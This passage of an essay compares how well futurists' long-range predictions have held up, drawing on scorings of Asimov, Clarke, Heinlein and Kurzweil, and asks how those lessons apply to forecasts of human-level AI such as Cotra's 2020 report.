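Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether thoughtful people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. As he describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and that fame didn't depend on their predictions being right. Arb used only their non-fiction, and Karnofsky counted only predictions at least 30 years ahead.

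| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct, out of all | Correct among difficult ones, ignoring ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Arb rated difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for predictions with no trend behind them. The last column covers ratings of 4 and 5. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road.

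Karnofsky calls Asimov impressive, Heinlein bad and Clarke somewhere in between, and concludes that their record as a group is fine. He admits that he has no numerical benchmark for "fine" and is relying on how hard the predictions look to him.

Some of the disagreement between the two reviews may come from their scoring standards. They mostly cover different people, but both discuss Kurzweil. His supporters claim 86% accuracy and cite a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. Volunteers scoring Kurzweil's 1999 book gave him 42% for 2009 and about 24% for 2019, and Karnofsky called the record in those results somewhere between mediocre and fine. The gap between 7% and 86% is far larger than any difference between methods in Mullins's table.

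Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to see whether non-obvious predictions sometimes came true, and he deliberately ignored how confident the forecasters had been. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb filled in a typical forecast range for each forecaster. Luu wanted to know whose reasoning to rely on, and for that purpose a confident forecaster who is usually wrong is worse than no forecaster at all. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky differed in the same way over Kahn and Wiener. Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean 90% to 95% and called them grossly overconfident, while Karnofsky thought a hit rate of about 45% on interesting predictions was respectable.

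Each also had an argument to support. Karnofsky was defending the idea that AI could make this the most important century in history, and Luu meant to use his findings to judge people who make such predictions.

### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Some of these findings may apply to AI predictions. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate in the 2013 study, and nothing about AI suggests an exception. The good record of forecasts about computers is also encouraging, but many of those forecasts were about machines becoming faster and cheaper, which is different from predicting what machines would be able to think.

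The advantage of trends is harder to transfer to forecasts of human-level AI. It applies most directly to things people already measure, such as next year's test scores or the price of computing. Human-level AI looks more like the events in the RAND report, which were new and loosely defined. The early AI forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000 missed its date, but under most readings such machines would count as having arrived by late 2026, so the verdict depends heavily on when the forecast is judged.

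The 30% rule would also give AI forecasts very different margins of error. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2052 would count as right if the event happened between 2043 and 2061. A forecast made in 2026 for 2030 would have a margin of little more than a year on each side.

Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than Asimov's because people have put far more work into them, including thousands of hours on reports at Open Philanthropy. The studies above didn't measure effort, so they don't test this claim, though it sounds reasonable. Cotra's report is the best known of the Open Philanthropy reports, and few forecasters now defend the date it predicted.

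Nobody seems to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that scores AI forecasts and sorts them by method. Sarma and colleagues found that no independent researchers had validated the influential models, and they recommend systematically comparing the models' predictions with outcomes as they occur. They also note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement makes the shift more believable, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate.

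Anyone who attempts such a study will have to group forecasts that define the predicted event in the same way before comparing methods. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates came from the same method and differed by 69 years because the questions were different.
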